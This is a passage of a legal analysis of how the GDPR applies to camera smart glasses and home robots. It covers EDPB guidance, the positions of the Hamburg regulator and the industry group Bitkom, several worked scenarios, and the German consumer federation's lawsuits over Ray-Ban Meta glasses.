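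The statement does not close the gap in Article 25, because a manufacturer that sells fully local glasses may still not be a controller.

The EDPB also wants warnings that people will notice. According to SmarterArticles, its suggestions include lights visible in many conditions, a shutter sound, spoken commands, opt-in phone alerts, and frames that look different from ordinary glasses. The glasses should not be able to record while something covers the indicator. The board notes that people can mistake a white light for a reflection of the sun, which fits what the Hamburg investigators saw outdoors.

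Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR*, stresses that the EDPB's eight-page statement is preliminary, names no manufacturer and binds no company. But the authorities on the board are the ones that investigate manufacturers, so a company that ignores the statement will probably face the same arguments in an investigation.

### What ticket inspectors must tell passengers

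In December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on when a Stockholm public transport company had to inform passengers filmed by its ticket inspectors' body cameras. Article 13 of the GDPR covers data collected from the person concerned and requires the company to inform them when it collects the data. Article 14 covers data from other sources. It usually gives the company up to a month to inform people, and excuses it if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

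The court applied Article 13 because a camera collects data directly from the person in front of it, even if that person does nothing. The company can provide the information in layers, with the most important facts on a sign that people see when the filming happens and the rest somewhere easy to find. PPC Land's account of how the Hamburg authority applied the ruling to glasses includes who is filming and why among the most important facts.

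A ticket inspector can meet this standard fairly easily with a uniform, a badge on the camera and notices in the carriage. A wearer has none of these, and bystanders cannot tell from a recording light who is filming or why.

Whether Article 13 or Article 14 applies matters for camera glasses because a controller could argue under Article 14 that it cannot contact every stranger on a pavement, while Article 13 has no such exception. An AI company might argue that Article 14 applies to it because it gets the picture from the wearer, not the stranger. That argument is weaker if the company also designed the camera and decides when the software triggers it, but the question remains open because the Stockholm case did not involve a separate AI provider.

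### Why consent rarely works

Consent is the obvious legal basis for filming a friend across the table. The wearer must explain what the glasses do and get the friend's agreement before filming, because the EDPB considers consent invalid if the wearer obtains it after recording.

Consent soon becomes impractical among strangers because everyone identifiable in the picture has to give it. If 20 passengers are in view and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. On average two will refuse, and the software can't leave them out unless it can tell which faces are theirs.

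Consent must also be informed. According to PPC Land, the Hamburg authority thinks bystanders would need to know that their data may go to Meta AI and, if the wearer has left training on, be used to develop its models. Few wearers could explain this accurately, especially during a short bus ride. The Polish data protection authority, UODO, tells wearers to obtain people's consent before recording or publishing anything that involves them, which is sound advice at a dinner party but hardly practical on a bus.

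The AI company is in a worse position than the wearer because it never meets the bystander. It also cannot rely on its contract with the wearer. Under the GDPR, a contract justifies processing a person's data only if that person is a party to it or has asked to become one, so a woman who accepts Meta's terms cannot accept them for her husband.

### The legitimate-interest test

Without consent, both the wearer and the company will usually have to rely on legitimate interest. Suppose a wearer at a railway station asks which platform a train leaves from, and the glasses photograph the departure board with a dozen travellers standing under it. The test has three steps:

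1. Someone must have a genuine and lawful interest. Catching a train easily qualifies. The company can also invoke the wearer's interest, because the law recognises the interests of third parties.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest. The system needs the line on the board that shows the train, but not the travellers.
3. The travellers' interests and rights must not outweigh the wearer's interest. It matters here how intrusive the processing is, whether they could expect it and whether they can object.

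The second step makes data minimisation a condition of having a legal basis. In 2019, in a case about cameras in the common areas of a Romanian block of flats, the Court of Justice held that necessity must be examined together with the minimisation principle. The owners had to consider, for instance, whether filming only at night would be enough, and they had to block or obscure images of areas where surveillance was unnecessary. Cropping is the equivalent for the picture of the departure board. If the glasses can crop out the travellers before uploading the picture, the company will struggle to argue that uploading them is necessary.

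Minimisation also helps at the third step, because a traveller has much less to object to if the server receives only a line of text from the board. The EDPB does not rule out legitimate interest, but it says that with "the current insufficient transparency" the balance would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training or for commercial purposes beyond the service the wearer asked for. This suggests answering the wearer's question is the easiest purpose to defend, provided the company takes only the data needed to answer it.

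The Hamburg authority thinks the balance of interests will favour the bystander in most everyday situations, because glasses can record covertly and a raised phone normally cannot. The wearer can shift the balance in their own favour by making people aware of the recording.

Blind and partially sighted wearers have a much better case. According to PPC Land, the authority accepts that finding one's way, identifying objects and taking part in social life may outweigh a bystander's interests, although someone must still assess each case. At the station, a sighted traveller can look up at the board, so a photo mainly saves effort, while a blind traveller may have no other way to read it without help. Photographing the board is therefore easier to justify at the necessity step for the blind traveller, but neither traveller needs other people's faces to find a platform.

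The authority also points out that a cane, guide dog or armband often identifies blind people. This is less convincing as a form of notice, because a cane does not show that the person's glasses have a camera, and many partially sighted people carry no sign of their condition. The argument also covers only the wearer's needs, so Meta could not use it to justify training a model on the same picture.

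Gathering evidence is another possible exception. In *Ryneš*, the court accepted that protecting one's property, health and life can be a legitimate interest, although the household exemption did not apply. A sociologist's report that the EDPB published alongside its statement found that people sometimes use smart glasses for watching one another and handling evidence. Someone who starts filming during an assault could well pass the test. Recording every conversation in case one turns into a dispute would be much harder to justify.

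### Where Hamburg and Bitkom disagree

The Hamburg authority puts much of the responsibility on wearers. Its report, as Reuter quotes it, concludes that recording people outside the wearer's close friends and family will be unlawful except in rare cases of legitimate interest. It likens a commuter whose glasses can analyse strangers to someone operating a body camera, and distinguishes both from a grandparent filming a birthday party. The wearer is a controller because they switch on the device and point it at the scene.

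The authority counts bystanders as identifiable if the glasses pick up a face, distinctive clothing or a name badge, or if the wearer mentions them to Meta AI by name. It also considers that the household exemption stops applying where others suffer a foreseeable disadvantage, such as being recorded covertly. Luxembourg's CNPD similarly says that filming passers-by in public is likely to fall under the GDPR, and that a private person could have serious difficulty showing a legal basis for it.

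Bitkom, whose members include companies that make and sell digital devices, distinguishes recording from processing in its November 2026 guide. A device records when it stores what its sensors capture, and processes when it uses sensor data for a moment to perform a function. On this view, a robot that detects a chair leg has not necessarily recorded the room. Bitkom also asks how transparent the processing is and what purpose it serves, and it prefers education and better product design to bans.

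The GDPR applies even to momentary processing. Collecting and using data both count as processing, however briefly they last, and the EDPB lists capturing alongside storing. How long the data is kept does matter in the balancing test. If a picture disappears within a second, nobody can reuse it later, so the bystander has less to fear.

Current products often do not fit Bitkom's description of momentary processing. When a wearer asks Meta's glasses a question, the picture goes to a server, and the voice recording can stay there for up to a year. Bitkom's argument works best for a device that processes everything locally and deletes it immediately.

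Hamburg's demand for a legal basis for processing strangers' faces makes sense, but its position is also weak in that it extends *Ryneš*, a case about a fixed security camera, to people who take an occasional picture. The EDPB cites the same three judgments for a narrow exemption and still exempts a wearer who shares a photo with one friend. The law firm Noerr, in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, recalls that German authorities once required the blurring of buildings on Google Street View and that Hamburg has since ended the automatic practice. Noerr takes this as a sign that strict rules can soon look excessive. The comparison is limited because a person, unlike a building, may object to being recognised in public.

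The EDPB's approach seems the most workable of the three because a regulator can examine the handful of companies that decide what the glasses upload, but cannot realistically supervise millions of wearers. Wearers who publish videos of strangers should still be responsible for doing so.

Governments have not settled the matter either. Soares reports that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a coordinated EU position, partly because they see gaps in the protection of bystanders. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, agreed that safeguards are needed but said she was confident in the existing rules.

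### Translating a menu

A man in a Lisbon restaurant looks at the menu through his smart glasses and asks for a translation. The picture the glasses take also shows a waiter with a name badge and a couple at the next table.

Under Hamburg's reasoning, the wearer needs a legal basis because the waiter and the couple are identifiable and the restaurant is open to the public. He has not asked for their consent. He also cannot rely on legitimate interest, because its second step requires the recording to be necessary, and a picture of the menu alone would have been enough. His request is therefore unlawful, but it would be lawful if he held the menu close enough to fill the frame.

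Under Bitkom's distinction, the glasses perform a function and record nothing, as long as neither they nor the server keeps the picture. The wearer has done nothing wrong. If the company stores the picture to improve its translations, it is making a recording for a new purpose and has to justify it.

The EDPB exempts personal translation in a private context but doesn't explain whether a restaurant is a private context. The man wearing the glasses certainly has a private purpose, so he is probably exempt. The AI company is not exempt, and it should have the glasses crop the picture to the menu before uploading it. Whether the wearer is exempt would then matter little, because bystanders would be recorded only for an instant before the glasses deleted their images.

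### Asking about a stranger

A man on a train likes another passenger's jacket and asks his smart glasses which brand it is. Because the question is about what she is wearing, cropping the image cannot remove her completely.

The Hamburg authority would treat the man as the controller of a covert recording, and the balance of interests would favour the passenger, who has no idea that a company is analysing her clothes. He would have to speak to her first, and he could then ask her about the jacket himself. Under Bitkom's distinction, a system that hides her face, reads the logo and deletes the picture has only performed a function. This result is more sensible for a jacket, because the answer contains nothing about her that he couldn't see for himself. But it holds only if the system actually hides her face and deletes the picture, and QGVM, for example, would do so most of the time but not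 always.

If someone wearing Meta's smart glasses asks them to identify a bystander by her face, the software has to process biometric data, which Article 9 of the GDPR bans except under narrow conditions. The Hamburg data protection authority says that both the wearer and Meta would have to meet those conditions if Meta switched on face recognition. In practice they would need the bystander's explicit consent, and without it the request would be unlawful.

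The distinction between recording and processing does not settle this case, because the man still knows the woman's name after the picture is deleted. The case therefore depends on Bitkom's separate question about purpose, which should lead to the same refusal. Hamburg's view has an advantage if the recognition runs entirely on the man's phone. Under that view, covert identification puts her at a foreseeable disadvantage, so the household exemption would not protect him and at least one person would be answerable under the GDPR.

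### A home robot and a visitor's post

A weekend guest leaves a hospital letter on the floor, and the host's robot vacuum photographs the letter to steer around it.

The Hamburg authority examined glasses, but its reasoning is easy to apply to robots. The host is exempt because the robot works inside a private home and the visitor is a close friend. But if the manufacturer trains its models on the pictures, the host could become jointly responsible for the data in her friend's hospital letter, as glasses wearers can for bystanders' data.

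Bitkom treats steering around an object as processing for a function. A robot that steers around a letter has recorded it if the robot saves a photo of the letter and shows it in an app, but not if it keeps only a map with an obstacle marked on it.

Both views therefore allow the robot to avoid the letter, and both hold the manufacturer responsible if it uploads the photo for its own purposes. The manufacturer would also struggle to pass the necessity step, because a robot can steer with a depth sensor instead of a camera. Pictures from iRobot's test machines ended up on social media, which shows why the upload is the more serious problem. Neither view protects the friend from a host who opens the app and reads the letter there.

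### The German consumer federation's lawsuits

On 24 November 2026 the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), Germany's federation of consumer organisations, announced legal action over Ray-Ban Meta glasses. According to Bergt (2026), in *Nutzung von Smart Glasses*, the vzbv has filed a claim against the company behind Ray-Ban and is only planning one against Meta, although the headline of its press release, *Smart Glasses*, states that it is suing both. Wagener (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta*, names the defendant as the Luxottica Group and the court as the Kammergericht, Berlin's higher regional court.

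The vzbv wants an injunction. It argues that the sellers should have told buyers that they cannot use the glasses in public while fully complying with data protection law, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *德国消费者保护组织起诉Meta，指控摄像头智能眼镜销售违反法规* (2026). Buyers therefore risk penalties they do not know about. The vzbv adds that the white light does not inform the public well enough, that wearers can hardly control what happens to the data, and that sellers should not shift responsibility onto wearers. La Rocco (2026), in *Smart Glasses*, reports that the vzbv also objects to Meta's advertising and the glasses' design.

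The first argument depends on something like Hamburg's view of the law. If the household exemption covered most ordinary use, buyers would face little risk and sellers would have little to warn them about. The Berlin judges may therefore have to decide how much the exemption covers. They could refer this question to the Court of Justice, which has not yet ruled on camera glasses.

Winning on the first argument alone might achieve very little for bystanders. The sellers could comply by including a leaflet that tells buyers to get consent from everyone they film. Wearers would then know about a duty that is almost impossible to fulfil, but the glasses would still upload the same pictures. The complaint about the design could do more because the companies, unlike the wearer, can change what the glasses do.
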